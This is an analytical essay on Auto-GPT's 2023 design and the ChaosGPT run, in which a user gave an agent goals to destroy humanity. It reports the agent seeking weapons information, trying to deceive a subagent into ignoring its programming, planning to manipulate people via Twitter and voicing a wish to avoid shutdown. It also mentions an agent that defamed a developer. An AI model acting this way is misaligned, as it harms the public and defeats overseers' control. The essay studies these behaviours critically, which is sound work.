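The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. It gave its reasoning, plan and "criticism" of itself under "thoughts", as in the prototype, along with a summary to say to the user. The command went in a separate field.

The main loop in Auto-GPT's code from that spring displayed the model's thoughts and proposed command, then waited for the user. The user could type "y" to approve the command, add a number to approve that many commands in a row, or type "n" to quit. The program passed any other input to the model as feedback and did not run the command. In the early versions, users approved each step by typing "NEXT COMMAND", as Richards had in the prototype's third log.

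Continuous mode removed the approval step. The project page advised against it, warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorize. Users could set a maximum number of steps or stop the program from the keyboard.

In the normal mode, a person had approved every action in the log, either individually or in a batch beforehand. The prompt ruled out "user assistance", but the user could give feedback at every pause, so a screenshot showing only the agent's thoughts can leave out a good deal of steering.

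### What changed in the prompt

The released prompt kept the prototype's structure but had a slightly smaller memory limit of about 4,000 words. The list of commands grew from twelve to nineteen or twenty, depending on the version. Most of the new commands were for handling files and for writing, testing and running code.

Richards had dropped the prototype's commands for registering accounts and clicking on websites. The agent could search the web, read pages and, in some versions, post tweets, but it had no command for sending email, opening an account or making a payment. It could have tried to write software to do these things, but otherwise an agent with the goal of increasing its net worth had no direct way to receive or spend money.

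Some versions of Auto-GPT also listed a command for the computer's shell, through which a program can do almost anything the user can. The command worked only if the user had switched it on. Otherwise, the program sent the model an error message that ended with an instruction not to try to bypass the restriction.

In the new prompt, Richards replaced the prototype's GPT-4 instances with GPT-3.5 agents "for delegation of simple tasks". He also replaced the instruction to review the growth of net worth with more general advice on self-criticism and the reminder "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient."

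That reminder appeared in the model's "criticism" of itself. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer with the username stevenic (2023) described spending a night running the prompt through GPT-4 by hand, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. At one point, the model wrote that generating too many story ideas would be "inefficient and wasteful". A reader who hadn't seen the prompt might mistake this for a concern the model had developed for its resources. In the same reply, the model started another agent, even though that would use more resources.

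### What a subagent could do

To start a subagent, the main agent issued a command called start_agent and supplied a name, a short description of the task and a prompt. The code for this command and Auto-GPT's *agent_manager.py*, the file that keeps track of subagents, are both short. Together they do roughly this:

```
start_agent(name, task, prompt):
    history = [ "You are {name}. Respond with: Acknowledged" ]
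    add MODEL(history) to history       # the acknowledgment
    add prompt to history
    reply = MODEL(history)              # the actual answer
    add reply to history
    store history under a number, with task as its label
    return reply to the main agent as text
```

Auto-GPT used the task description only to label the subagent in a list and never sent it to the subagent. The input for the subagent's first answer contained its name, its own acknowledgment and the main agent's prompt. If the user had turned on the speech feature, a synthetic voice announced that the new agent was "Reporting for duty!", a line written by a programmer.

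After answering, the subagent was a stored conversation and did nothing more unless the main agent sent it another message. When the main agent "deleted" a subagent, the program removed that conversation from the list.

A subagent could not issue commands. It had no system prompt or list of commands, and the program did not look for commands in its answers. If a subagent wrote a correctly formatted start_agent command, the program would pass it to the main agent as ordinary text, and a new agent would start only if the main agent repeated the command in its next reply. Only the main agent could start subagents, and it could start as many as the user would approve and pay for.

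So the claims that Auto-GPT spawned agents recursively were wrong about the released program, at least if "recursive" means that agents start agents that start more agents. Wikipedia's article on Auto-GPT in May 2023, for example, referred to "recursive instances". The program did feed the model's output back into later calls, but any ordinary agent loop does that. ChaosGPT's subagent, in a run from early April, was presumably a stored conversation of the same kind.

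### Why the main agent delegated at all

In the flower-story run, the model first searched for the meanings of different flowers. Its next command started a subagent called "Idea Generator" to write a one-sentence story summary, which GPT-4 could have written itself. The model did not pass on the search results, so the subagent had to write about the meanings of flowers without them.

Later, the model had to pick one of several story ideas. It wrote a small Python program containing the ideas and their ratings, and submitted it for evaluation. Stevenic then added a command called make_choice, and the model used that instead to choose a story about a botanist.

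The model did much the same in the prototype's third log, where it delegated its choice of a business idea. Neither prompt had a command for making a decision, so the model used what was available, another instance in one run and a Python program in the other. Two runs by people who were also changing the prompt are too little evidence to say that the command list explains every delegation, but the list explains these two without assuming that the model wanted more capacity.

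Stevenic concluded that the extra agents sounded cool but were unnecessary, because they made no decision that the main model couldn't have made. Removing them cut the number of model calls roughly in half. Another user disagreed, arguing that a single conversation is biased by what has already been said in it, and that using separate prompts can produce disagreement and better decisions. This argument has some merit. *Deep Agent*, a current guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends subagents for long tasks because each gets a fresh context and returns only a summary. Delegation can be useful, but it wasn't needed for a one-sentence story idea.

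### Plans for real recursion

Auto-GPT's contributors knew the existing command was inadequate. One open request on GitHub asked for the program to delegate subtasks to "other instances of itself". In April, the contributor waynehamadi offered code toward this in Auto-GPT's *REST API* proposal, and reported running 20 full agents at once, each with its own loop. People would start and stop the agents from a web browser at first, and an "AGI" would eventually do this instead. Agents running in the same process shared one memory and would have interfered with each other, so waynehamadi added an option to run them without memory.

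On 5 May, the core team apologized for the delay in handling proposals like this one, saying it was rebuilding the program's core. Another contributor, Boostrix, suggested in Auto-GPT's *Implement structured planning & evaluation* that the model should split a task into subtasks, split those again, and work through them as a queue. A maintainer replaced this with a more modest plan to add a step for checking progress. In a discussion of Auto-GPT's performance that began in September 2023, a contributor had still only "tinkered with" recursive subagents.

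*AutoGPT 子 Agent 派生架构重构* (蔡怀权 [Cai Huaiquan], 2026) describes newer Auto-GPT code in which a subagent is an ordinary agent with its own loop and can start further agents. By default, the code limits nesting to five levels and each agent to 25 subagents. This design is closer to a multiplying swarm of agents than the 2023 program was.

### Who asked for money and computing power?

No surviving first-hand report with a date, prompt and log seems to show a released Auto-GPT agent asking for money, computing power or an API key (the code that lets a program charge model calls to someone's account). Such requests from the people around the program are much easier to find.

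The best-known appeal for money was on Auto-GPT's project page, where Richards, the developer, asked visitors to help cover the costs of development. He explained that a full day's work could easily cost $20 in calls to OpenAI's models. But the same page introduced the program as an AI that increases its net worth and invited readers to follow a Twitter account belonging to "the AI itself", so a careless reader could easily have concluded that the AI was raising funds.

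In the April discussion of running several agents, waynehamadi asked Richards to open a bank account for the project so that supporters could pay for an API key for automated tests, and promised $100. In May, Boostrix suggested that volunteers could connect their copies of Auto-GPT in a network to share computing power, much as people lend computers to the search for alien signals. All of these requests for money, an API key and computing power came from people.

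AgentGPT, a website where people could try a similar agent without installing anything, displayed a message from its developers about the usage limit when the free demonstration ran out. Tom's Guide's *Auto-GPT is a new AI that does the work for you* (2023) quotes the message, which apologized that "our agents" could not run for too long and invited users to supply their own API key for longer runs. Out of context, this looks like an agent asking for the means to keep going.

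The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents never made such requests, because most users didn't publish their logs. But an agent asking for its own API key would have been well worth posting, and people were posting much less remarkable things. A journalist at Tom's Hardware complained that many Twitter boasts about Auto-GPT involved tasks it couldn't do, or vague ones such as a business plan for an imaginary startup. The project page also encouraged some selective reporting. It had a warning that the program might do badly in real business, and a request that users share their results if it did well.

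If a log did turn up, the goals would be the first thing to check, because a plan to raise money would mean little under the default ones. A request to the user would be a little more interesting, because the prompt ruled out user assistance, but models often ignore one line of a long prompt. The case to take seriously would be one like the flight-booking example, with a goal unrelated to raising money and a real shortage. The log might also contain failed attempts, such as an invented command called "request_funds", which the program would reject by name.

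### What a run cost

OpenAI charged by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. According to Tom's Guide, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Take a run of 50 steps, each with 3,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens:

- Input: 50 × 3,500 = 175,000 tokens, which cost $5.25.
- Output: 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, which cost $1.50.
- Total: $6.75, or 13.5 cents per step.

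Most of the money went on input, because the program sent the goals, commands and recent history again at every step. Richards's $20 would have paid for about three such runs. An agent trying to increase its net worth would have started by losing money, and it had no easy way to notice, since the prompt from 18 April mentions that commands have a cost but gives no prices or record of spending.

GPT-3.5 cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so the same 50 steps would have cost 40 cents. That low price is enough reason for Richards to have offered GPT-3.5 subagents for simple tasks.

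The main agent also may not always have been GPT-4. The project page described the program as driven by GPT-4, but a programmer wrote in a comment in the main loop that the code "hardcodes the model to use GPT3.5". A line in the April code for calling the model also selects the "fast" model, the setting that start_agent used. Many people who thought they were watching GPT-4 may therefore have been watching GPT-3.5. The journalist at Tom's Hardware estimated that each request might cost part of a penny, which fits GPT-3.5 (about 0.8 cents for 4,000 tokens) and not GPT-4, although some users had no access to GPT-4 anyway. A screenshot from this period is weak evidence about either model unless it includes the settings.

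### Loops and forgetting

Cost was one reason to stop a run, but many runs stopped making progress before cost became a problem. One user in the April discussion complained that the model had "goldfish memory" and kept repeating the same four or five steps.

Auto-GPT can repeat a step because the limit on input forces it to leave out earlier ones. Suppose each call has room for 3,500 tokens, the fixed prompt takes up 1,000, and every step adds 600 tokens of replies and results. Only about four past steps will fit, so the program then has to leave out the oldest, perhaps a web search. Unless the memory system retrieves that step, the model's input includes the original goal but no record of the search, so the model searches again.

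The memory system was supposed to prevent this, but it could make things worse. Stevenic noticed that the program seemed to include each reply twice, once from memory and once from the recent history, which wasted scarce space. Waynehamadi found that old memories overwhelmed GPT-3.5 so badly that it forgot its goals, and that running with no memory often worked better. The goals were still in the prompt on every call, but the model failed to use them. The developers had tried to reduce such distraction by ending every call with a reminder to choose the next command.

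Another common problem was errors that the agent didn't notice. In the September discussion, an Auto-GPT maintainer wrote that agents often failed to recognize that an action had gone wrong and carried on as if nothing had. Small error rates add up quickly over a long run. If 3% of steps contain an unnoticed error, only about 22% of 50-step runs will avoid one (0.97^50).

Loops also make it harder to judge whether an agent is persistent. An agent may write "find funding" on twenty successive turns because it is pursuing that goal, or just because it has lost the record of its earlier turns.

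### Self-improvement without a better model

The prompt listed a command to "get improved code", and some versions could download a public code repository. An agent could therefore have obtained Auto-GPT's own Python code, asked for improvements and saved the result. This is probably the most that "self-improving" could mean for the released program.

Even this took several steps. The improvement command sent code and suggestions to a model and returned new code as text. The agent then had to save the text to a file, and someone had to start the new version, because a running Python program doesn't normally reload its own files. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so Auto-GPT could send them text but had no way to change them.

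Better scaffolding can still help a good deal. Stevenic fixed the flower prompt by passing the search results to the subagent, and halved the number of calls by dropping subagents. After further work on error handling, stevenic reported about 100 calls in a row without an error. A person made these changes. If Auto-GPT had made them to itself, its next run would have been cheaper and more reliable, but the same model would have chosen the next changes with no better judgment.

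It would also have needed to find out which changes worked. The maintainer warned that changing a single word in a prompt could have unpredictable effects, and said developers should judge prompts by their average performance. Testing one edit with 20 runs of the old version and 20 of the new, at $6.75 per run, would have cost $270.

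## ChaosGPT: the run told to destroy humanity

Auto-GPT accepted whatever goals a user typed in. On 5 April 2023, six days after its release, an anonymous user published a video of a run whose first goal was to destroy humanity. Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt* gives the video's title as "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". The user also gave the agent's name, ChaosGPT, to a YouTube channel and a Twitter account.

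The author does not seem to have published a log, so the best evidence comes from journalists who watched the video and copied text from the screen. They agree on the main steps but disagree about the order of some and which model was running.

### A persona and five goals

For the agent's role, the author chose a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) printed the five goals, each with an explanation. In shortened form, they were:

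1. Destroy humanity, which the AI regards as a threat to itself and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by gathering as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for the AI's own amusement.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, working on people's emotions through social media and "brainwashing its followers".
5. Attain immortality by continuing to exist, replicating and evolving.

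The explanations read like notes on a film villain. Someone who only wanted the job done would have no reason to mention that the AI enjoys it. The explanations also make role-play very likely, because the model has learned from many stories about this kind of AI.

Goals two and five, which cover resources and self-preservation, matter most for the theory. Both are on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, but the prompt's author assigned them as final goals. When ChaosGPT wrote about gaining power or staying in operation, it was following its prompt, much as Entrepreneur-GPT was when it looked for ways to make money.

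The author also switched on continuous mode, so the program carried out commands without waiting for approval. The video shows Auto-GPT's standard warning about this mode, then the goals, and then the user confirming the start of the run. Auto-GPT displayed this confirmation prompt when it reloaded an agent from saved settings, so the author may have run ChaosGPT before recording the video.

### A weapons search and two tweets

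In its first reply, quoted by the technology site Futurism, the agent wrote that it had to find the most destructive weapons in existence before it could plan how to use them. Its plan was to search the web, write an article about the results, and then work the weapons into its long-term strategy. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need other GPT agents to help.

The article is an odd step, since writing one doesn't bring anyone closer to having a weapon. But it closely resembles the work of Entrepreneur-GPT, which researched a topic, wrote posts about it and looked for readers. In both cases the model had a vast goal and a few commands for handling text, and it resorted to something like content marketing.

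The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever detonated, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the model then decided to tweet about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". According to The Decoder, the agent reasoned that it would first need power to have such a weapon, that manipulating people seemed the best way to get power, and that Twitter seemed the best place to manipulate a lot of people legally. IFLScience quotes the model's remark that Twitter had over 300 million active users.

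The first tweet, at 9:21 that morning, contained the bomb's name, a question about what would happen if the agent got hold of one, and closing hashtags for chaos, destruction and domination. The second, at 9:36, described humans as destructive and selfish and included the line "we must eliminate them before they cause more harm to our planet". The Decoder quotes the agent's reasoning for the second tweet, which was that such a claim would stir people's emotions and make them easier to win over to violent plans.

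The chain from bomb to power to people to Twitter is the closest the first video comes to showing instrumental reasoning, and each link is a plausible means to the one before. But most of the links were already in the settings. Goal two mentioned power, and goal four mentioned manipulation, social media and followers. The concern for the planet in the second tweet came from goal one. The concern about legality came from Richards's prompt, which instructed every Auto-GPT agent to choose simple strategies with no legal complications. The model added the bomb as a topic, the choice of Twitter and the order of the steps.

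It is also hard to see how the steps served the final goal. Learning which bomb was the biggest doesn't help anyone get one, and none was available because the Soviet Union never put the Tsar Bomba into service. Vice inferred that the agent thought nuclear war was the easiest route to extinction, but the reported steps include no comparison with other routes. The tweets suit the character much better than the goal, since anyone who seriously intended to destroy humanity would have a good reason not to tweet about it.

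When Vice first reported on the run, a day after the video, the agent's only effect on the world had been those two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

### The subagent that declined

The model had said it needed help, so at some point in the video it started a GPT-3.5 subagent to research weapons. Vice reports that this happened after the model decided to tweet about the bomb, while IFLScience reports that the agent turned to Twitter only after failing to recruit help. Vice's order is probably correct, because it describes the video in more detail.

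The subagent answered that it was focused only on peace. The main agent then planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. That didn't work either, and the main agent went back to searching the web by itself.

This exchange is the best evidence of goal-directed behavior in the run. The model met an obstacle that the settings hadn't mentioned, tried to get around it, and switched to another method when that failed. The word "manipulative" in the persona probably suggested deception, and by then there was plenty of advice online about talking chatbots out of their rules, so the model may not have come up with the approach itself. But nobody had told it to manipulate this target, or when to do it.

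The delegation was less impressive. The idea of using a subagent came from Auto-GPT's prompt. The subagent had no commands, so even if it had been willing, it could only have written down what it had learned in training. The main agent could already search the web, so recruiting the subagent would have gained it almost nothing. As far as the reports show, the model tried once to persuade the subagent and did not try a second one.

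The subagent's refusal is more informative than the main agent's attempt to recruit it. Auto-GPT did not pass the main agent's persona or goals on to the subagent. If the main agent was also running on GPT-3.5, as The Decoder says, the same model planned the end of humanity in one conversation and declined to help in another. The main difference between the two conversations was the prompt. We would expect this if the model was playing a role, and it is hard to reconcile with the model having a goal of its own.

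*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says the project behind ChaosGPT "bypassed the AI's safety filters". None of the reports from April 2023 mention a method more technical than putting a villainous persona in the prompt. The persona was apparently enough to bypass the filters in the main agent, but the model's safety training still had an effect in a conversation without the persona.

### The model, the modifications and the recording

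It is uncertain which model ran the main agent, because the sources disagree and none gives evidence. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official API. NDTV says ChaosGPT was based on GPT-4, and IFLScience repeats the Auto-GPT project's description of its program as driven by GPT-4. One user in *ChaosGPT*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum, thought the system used mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the subagents.

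GPT-3.5 is the better guess. Anyone who relied on the project page would have written GPT-4 even if it was wrong, and Auto-GPT's code from that April selected GPT-3.5 for the main agent in at least some versions. The Decoder's claim that the run used GPT-3.5 contradicts the project page, so its journalist probably didn't copy it from there, though the prompt's mention of GPT-3.5 agents could have caused a mix-up. If the guess is right, the clumsiness of the run is very weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with the same settings.

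The video's description called ChaosGPT a modified version of Auto-GPT but gave little detail. Futurism lists the agent's tools as web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code, all of which were standard. The list doesn't include posting to Twitter, so the modification may have been a command for tweeting. Or ChaosGPT's creator may have copied the tweets across by hand, as Richards did for Entrepreneur-GPT when he acted as its "body". The creator almost certainly opened the Twitter account, because the released Auto-GPT had no command for registering one.

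None of the journalists says whether the author edited the video. It lasts roughly 25 minutes, and the two tweets went out 15 minutes apart, so it could be a nearly continuous recording, though it may still contain cuts. An agent in continuous mode has no natural stopping point, so the author at least chose where the recording ended.

### The second video and the campaign for followers

The author later posted another video, in which the agent changed its approach. Harrison Dupré quotes its reasoning at length in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*. The model proposed starting with the more achievable goals and went through the list. Destroying humanity "might require me to gain more power and resources", which it didn't have. Global dominance would also take a lot of resources and might fail. Chaos would be easy to cause but wouldn't bring the agent closer to its end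 goal. That left manipulation, which it could begin with what it already had.

The remark about power and resources expresses the instrumental convergence thesis. The agent then set aside the goals that needed many resources and picked one that needed few, whereas the thesis would suggest trying to get more resources. This was a sensible choice for an agent with five goals, and it fits Bostrom's caveat that seeking resources may not be worth the effort for an agent with no easy way to get them. The model did write that controlling people might bring it closer to its ultimate objective, so in a loose sense it treated influence as a resource, but influence over people was already its fourth assigned goal.

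A run with only the first goal would have been a better test. The model would have had no easier goal to switch to, and goals two and five could not have been the source of any interest in money, computing power or staying in operation.

Under the new four-step plan, the agent would analyze the comments on its earlier tweets, answer them with a tweet promoting its cause, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to influence people's emotions. The last step is almost a copy of the explanation attached to goal four.

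Under "criticism", the model wrote that manipulation could backfire and that its methods should be legal, to avoid "legal complications". This is nearly the wording of Richards's prompt. It also wrote that it should not expose itself to authorities who might shut it down before it achieved its objectives.

That last remark follows the same logic as Omohundro's chess robot, and taken by itself it is the clearest instrumental reasoning in either video. But the agent's fifth goal was already to ensure its continued existence, and the worry about being shut down had no visible effect on what it did. The plan contained no step for hiding. The agent kept announcing its intentions on a public Twitter account under its own name, and around this time it tweeted "I am here to stay" there.

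By 9 April the account was replying to commenters. It told one that its programming was flawless and promised another that supporters would be "rewarded under our rule". Know Your Meme reproduces tweets that each contain replies to two different users. The model may have received a batch of comments and written a single block of text in response, which the program or the author then posted whole. The reports don't say who chose the comments. If the author did, the author had considerable influence over how entertaining the exchanges were.

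The account grew from 19 followers to over 7,000 by the time IFLScience wrote about it, and to about 10,000 by the time of Harrison Dupré's article. The agent had set out to gain followers, but this growth is weak evidence of successful resource-seeking because it came after Vice, Futurism and other outlets had covered the story, and the first video had drawn 119,000 views within a week. Harrison Dupré guessed that most of the followers were there to watch, and found far more derision than praise in the comments. The publicity was about an AI with orders to destroy humanity, and ChaosGPT's author had supplied those orders. Nothing suggests that the agent's research on manipulation contributed to the growth or that its tweets converted anyone.

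### The end of the account, and its author

Twitter eventually banned the account. Users on OpenAI's forum mention the ban without giving a date or a reason. One of them thought it was undeserved, saying that the whole thing was obviously a joke and that the account had even posted its secret reasoning.

Another user in the thread asked whether ChaosGPT was still running, since the program would stop as soon as its owner's laptop was off. The answer affects how persistent we should consider the agent. Harrison Dupré explained the second video by continuous mode, but the video's review of all five goals would also fit the start of a new run. The mention of earlier tweets shows only that the model received some record of them, perhaps from a saved file or from the author. If the author restarted the program, the project continued from one week to the next mostly because the author was still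 interested in it.

The reports do not identify the person who set up ChaosGPT. NDTV attributed the five goals to "experts", but the other reports describe a single anonymous user. That user had access to OpenAI's models, could set up Auto-GPT within days of its release, and made the Twitter account follow only OpenAI's account.

ChaosGPT's author doesn't seem to have given an explanation of the project, so we don't know how many runs there were, what the author changed between them, or whether the author stepped in. The anonymous operator of a more recent agent, MJ Rathbun, did give one in February 2026, after the agent had published a defamatory article about a software maintainer who rejected its code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and described the set-up, including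 the use of several different models. Such an account may be self-serving, but outsiders can check it against the agent's behavior.

### Can a staged run be evidence?

Many people who saw ChaosGPT thought it was made for show. A commenter on Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, wrote that ChaosGPT's author looked like "somebody trying to maximize entertainment, not a working product". A user on OpenAI's forum noticed that the agent made all the classic villain's mistakes, and suggested this was because so much text is about villains in films and cartoons. Real people who want power rarely say they aim to take over the world, so the model would have had fewer realistic examples to learn from.

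There is a very strong case that the ChaosGPT run was theater, since the persona, the hashtags and the YouTube channel were all suited to an audience. If the model was playing a villain, its output reflects what villains usually say and is very weak evidence of what AI agents tend to want.

The run is still useful as evidence, because a person really did order an AI agent to destroy humanity, whatever the motive. It was the first known case with Auto-GPT, and it came six days after the release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* connected the run to the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each take a harmful action independently, it takes only one of them to do it, however sensible the rest are. If a share *p* of users would give such an order, the chance that at least one of *N* users gives it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance is about 63%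 with 100,000 users and over 99% with 500,000.

ChaosGPT also matters because it took little skill to set up. In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio argued that people will probably be able to give advanced AI systems goals in ordinary language, which would make it easy for almost anyone to assign a terrible one. A commenter on Herd's post had been worrying about subtle ways an AI's training might go wrong, and was shaken to realize that "some idiot" might just set up a "ChaosGPT-5 in 10 minutes".

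We can learn something about malicious use from ChaosGPT even though it was a joke, because the program sends the same prompt to the model and carries out the same commands whatever the user's motive. Someone running it as a joke would presumably stop it if it began to do real damage, but in continuous mode the damage might happen before they did. A malicious user would probably also try harder, by dropping the Twitter account, giving the agent narrower tasks and correcting its mistakes. The video is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could have achieved, even in 2023.

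The run's failure is still somewhat informative. An author who wanted a frightening video had reason to show the agent at its most capable, but the run produced only a few web searches and two tweets. The author's help might have explained an alarming result, but it is harder to explain away such a weak one, although the author may have been happy with it because incompetence is also funny. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* called the run "merely a warning", since ChaosGPT couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. ARC's tests of GPT-4 are stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because the testers were trying to find out what the model could do.

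The run cannot show that an agent with a harmless goal would become dangerous. Herd and the commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter argued that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than Auto-GPT with a request for cookies, because the danger comes from optimizing hard for any goal. That might be true of a far more capable agent, but it wasn't true in practice of the 2023 program, which would presumably have responded by looking up cookie recipes. Herd replied that a demonstration would be more convincing if an agent arrived at destroying humanity as a subgoal of some other objective. In another comment, Herd described ChaosGPT as aligned, at least initially, with the intent of the person who started it, though not with the values of humanity.

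Bengio's essay also distinguishes these two dangers. In the first, a "genocidal human" deliberately gives a powerful AI the goal of destruction. In the second, people give the AI an acceptable goal and it adopts a harmful subgoal while pursuing it. ChaosGPT is an early and weak example of the first danger and gives almost no information about the second.

The immortality goal also belongs with the first danger. In a written statement to US senators, Bengio said that the simplest way to lose control of AI would be for a person to tell a powerful autonomous system to make self-preservation its primary goal. ChaosGPT's author did something close to this, though immortality was only fifth on the list of goals. Because the goal was assigned, the run can't be used to test instrumental convergence, since nobody can tell whether the model would have come to value its own survival unprompted. But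 a capable agent with that goal could be dangerous even if a person assigned it.

The run was safer than its goals suggest because the agent depended on OpenAI's servers for every step, and OpenAI could have ended the run by closing the author's account. A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that no single company could stop an agent running on an open-source model this way.

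## How the press, the public and researchers reacted in 2023

Auto-GPT was popular with programmers before most people had heard of ChaosGPT. On GitHub, where Richards published the code, users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) lists Auto-GPT with 2,104 stars on 2 April, three days after its release. By 14 April it had 59,090, slightly more than the recommendation code Twitter had recently published, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, wrote that Auto-GPT passed 100,000 on 21 April, which put it ahead of Kubernetes and Node.js, two tools that much of the internet runs on. BabyAGI had about 12,000 stars.

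Auto-GPT gained nearly 5,000 GitHub stars a day in the first half of April 2023 and nearly 6,000 a day the following week. Growth had slowed to about 200 stars a week by 1 November 2026, when Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* gives a total of 187,900. The project therefore got more than half of that total in its first 22 days.

People could star Auto-GPT without running it. It had 8,177 forks (users' own copies of the code) on 14 April, about one for every seven stars, and some of those copies were probably never used either. AgentGPT, a website that let people try an agent without installing anything, is a better sign of how many people wanted to see one work. VentureBeat reported that the site had over 280,000 users nine days after its launch on 8 April.

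On 12 April, Inquirer Technology counted 105,000 views of ChaosGPT's first video, and Know Your Meme gives 119,000 for the first week. In that week, the tweet about the Tsar Bomba got about 160 likes and the one about eliminating humans about 400. Most people who heard of ChaosGPT probably did so through the press rather than from its videos or tweets.

### An AI "bent on world domination"

Some coverage described ChaosGPT as an AI with wishes of its own. On 11 April, the headline of BGR's *AI bot tweets out plan to 'eliminate' humanity* (2023) continued "in order to save Earth", which gave the bot a motive. The article attributed the tweet to continuous mode, but that setting only removes the approval step. The plan to eliminate humanity came from the goals the user had typed in.

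The next day, *Meet ChaosGPT* (Eliaçık, 2023) introduced readers to "an AI chatbot bent on world domination". Its subheading called the chatbot ChatGPT's evil cousin, and the article called it malicious and hostile.

Fox News found ChaosGPT's "commitment to the objective" unsettling, though the same article said that a user had assigned the five goals. The article also reported that the bot had warned people to use it at their own risk, but a programmer had written that warning for users as part of Auto-GPT's standard text about continuous mode. BGR and Fox News both attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI, which made a hobby project look like the product of a leading AI company.

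Vice's first report, published a day after the video, made clear in its headline that a person had made the request: "Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity': This Is What Happened". Unlike much of the later coverage, the article distinguished this from the catastrophe AI theorists had mostly worried about, in which an AI kills everyone as a byproduct of an innocuous goal such as making paperclips. A user on Auto-GPT's Discord server had posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", and Vice's writer disagreed, at least for now.

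Futurism also treated the run mainly as a failure. The article called it worrying mostly because of the human motives behind it and ended by wishing the program better luck next time.

Several articles were alarmist in some places and sober in others. Inquirer Technology's headline reported ChaosGPT as saying that it "wants" to destroy humanity, but the text explained that the program had no motivations or intentions. The article compared it to a child who is told to clean a bedroom and works out that this means putting the toys away. IFLScience opened by regretting that an AI was trying to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this", but later called its attempts pretty laughable.

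Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, a follow-up on the second video, also described a program that "hopes" to destroy humans and then, within a few sentences, told readers that they did not have much to fear at present. By the end, it described the bot's output as an echo of science fiction, social media and other human writing, which is close to the role-play explanation.

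Verbs like "wants" and "hopes" are common shorthand for describing software, but here they obscured the fact that matters most for the theory, which is that a person gave ChaosGPT its goal. A reader who saw only the headlines from BGR or Eliaçık could easily have concluded that an AI had come up with the idea of destroying humanity. Inquirer Technology wrote that numerous news outlets had treated ChaosGPT as definitive proof that AI is destructive, but it didn't name any. A handful of articles isn't enough to establish which kind of coverage most people saw.

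Coverage of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI was calmer. In a *Fortune* headline on 15 April, Kahn asked whether we should be scared of BabyAGI. He wrote that it was "not Skynet in diapers", but that agents of this kind could be used for cyberattacks, fraud and misinformation, or might buy things their users hadn't meant to buy. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told him that the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI, but he could also easily imagine situations in which such agents would be hard to control. A Tom's Hardware journalist who tried both programs couldn't find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

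### What people made of watching an agent think

Seth Herd, whose LessWrong post drew many of the comments on ChaosGPT, thought that agents like these would shift opinion because people could read their reasoning. It was in plain English, so a viewer needed no technical background to follow an agent as it looked for the most destructive weapon. Vice's writer found the reasoning the most interesting part of the video. Herd also argued that anyone could now build an agent, since it took only a few days and the model could write much of the code.

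Auto-GPT's prompt required these thoughts on every turn, which weakens the first point. People who changed their views after watching ChaosGPT "think" may have been responding partly to a text template.

Herd also predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking things up and acting on them. A commenter on the post later asked whether this had happened, and answered, "At least not obviously." In a retrospective comment, someone who appears to be Herd conceded that progress had been a bit slower than expected, but still thought such agents were likely to become the first dangerous ones.

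Other forum users drew opposite conclusions from the same video. One was less worried about GPT-4 and its successors after seeing how badly ChaosGPT planned, which they took as some evidence that connecting language models together wouldn't produce a general intelligence. Another had tried both Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and was surprised by how quickly they went off track on simple jobs, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list. That user came to think that ordinary chats go well in large part because a person constantly makes small corrections.

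One angry commenter wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted, and feared that people would learn to laugh at an AI told to hurt them instead of being outraged. A reply predicted that politicians would act only after something bad had happened, since late-night comedians would make fun of anyone who tried to outlaw a chatbot. Someone else thought existing law already covered the dangerous cases, because a person who rolls a boulder down a hill can be charged with reckless endangerment even if it misses everyone. By that standard, ChaosGPT's author probably had little to fear, because the agent posed little danger.

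### Mowshowitz's case for weak agents

In *On AutoGPT*, an essay from the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what the program had accomplished. He first answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then allowed that some people found it useful for market research. He was struck by how few users were sharing results. His observation and the complaint at Tom's Hardware about boasting on Twitter can both be right if people were posting about what their agents were going to do rather than what they had done.

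He called Auto-GPT harmless for now and was glad that people were building such things early, because this could avoid what he called an agent overhang. If companies improved their language models for five more years before anyone put one in a loop, the first agents would appear suddenly with five years' worth of extra ability, and nobody would have experience controlling them. Building agents from weak models first lets them get stronger gradually, which gives people a chance to notice problems and correct them.

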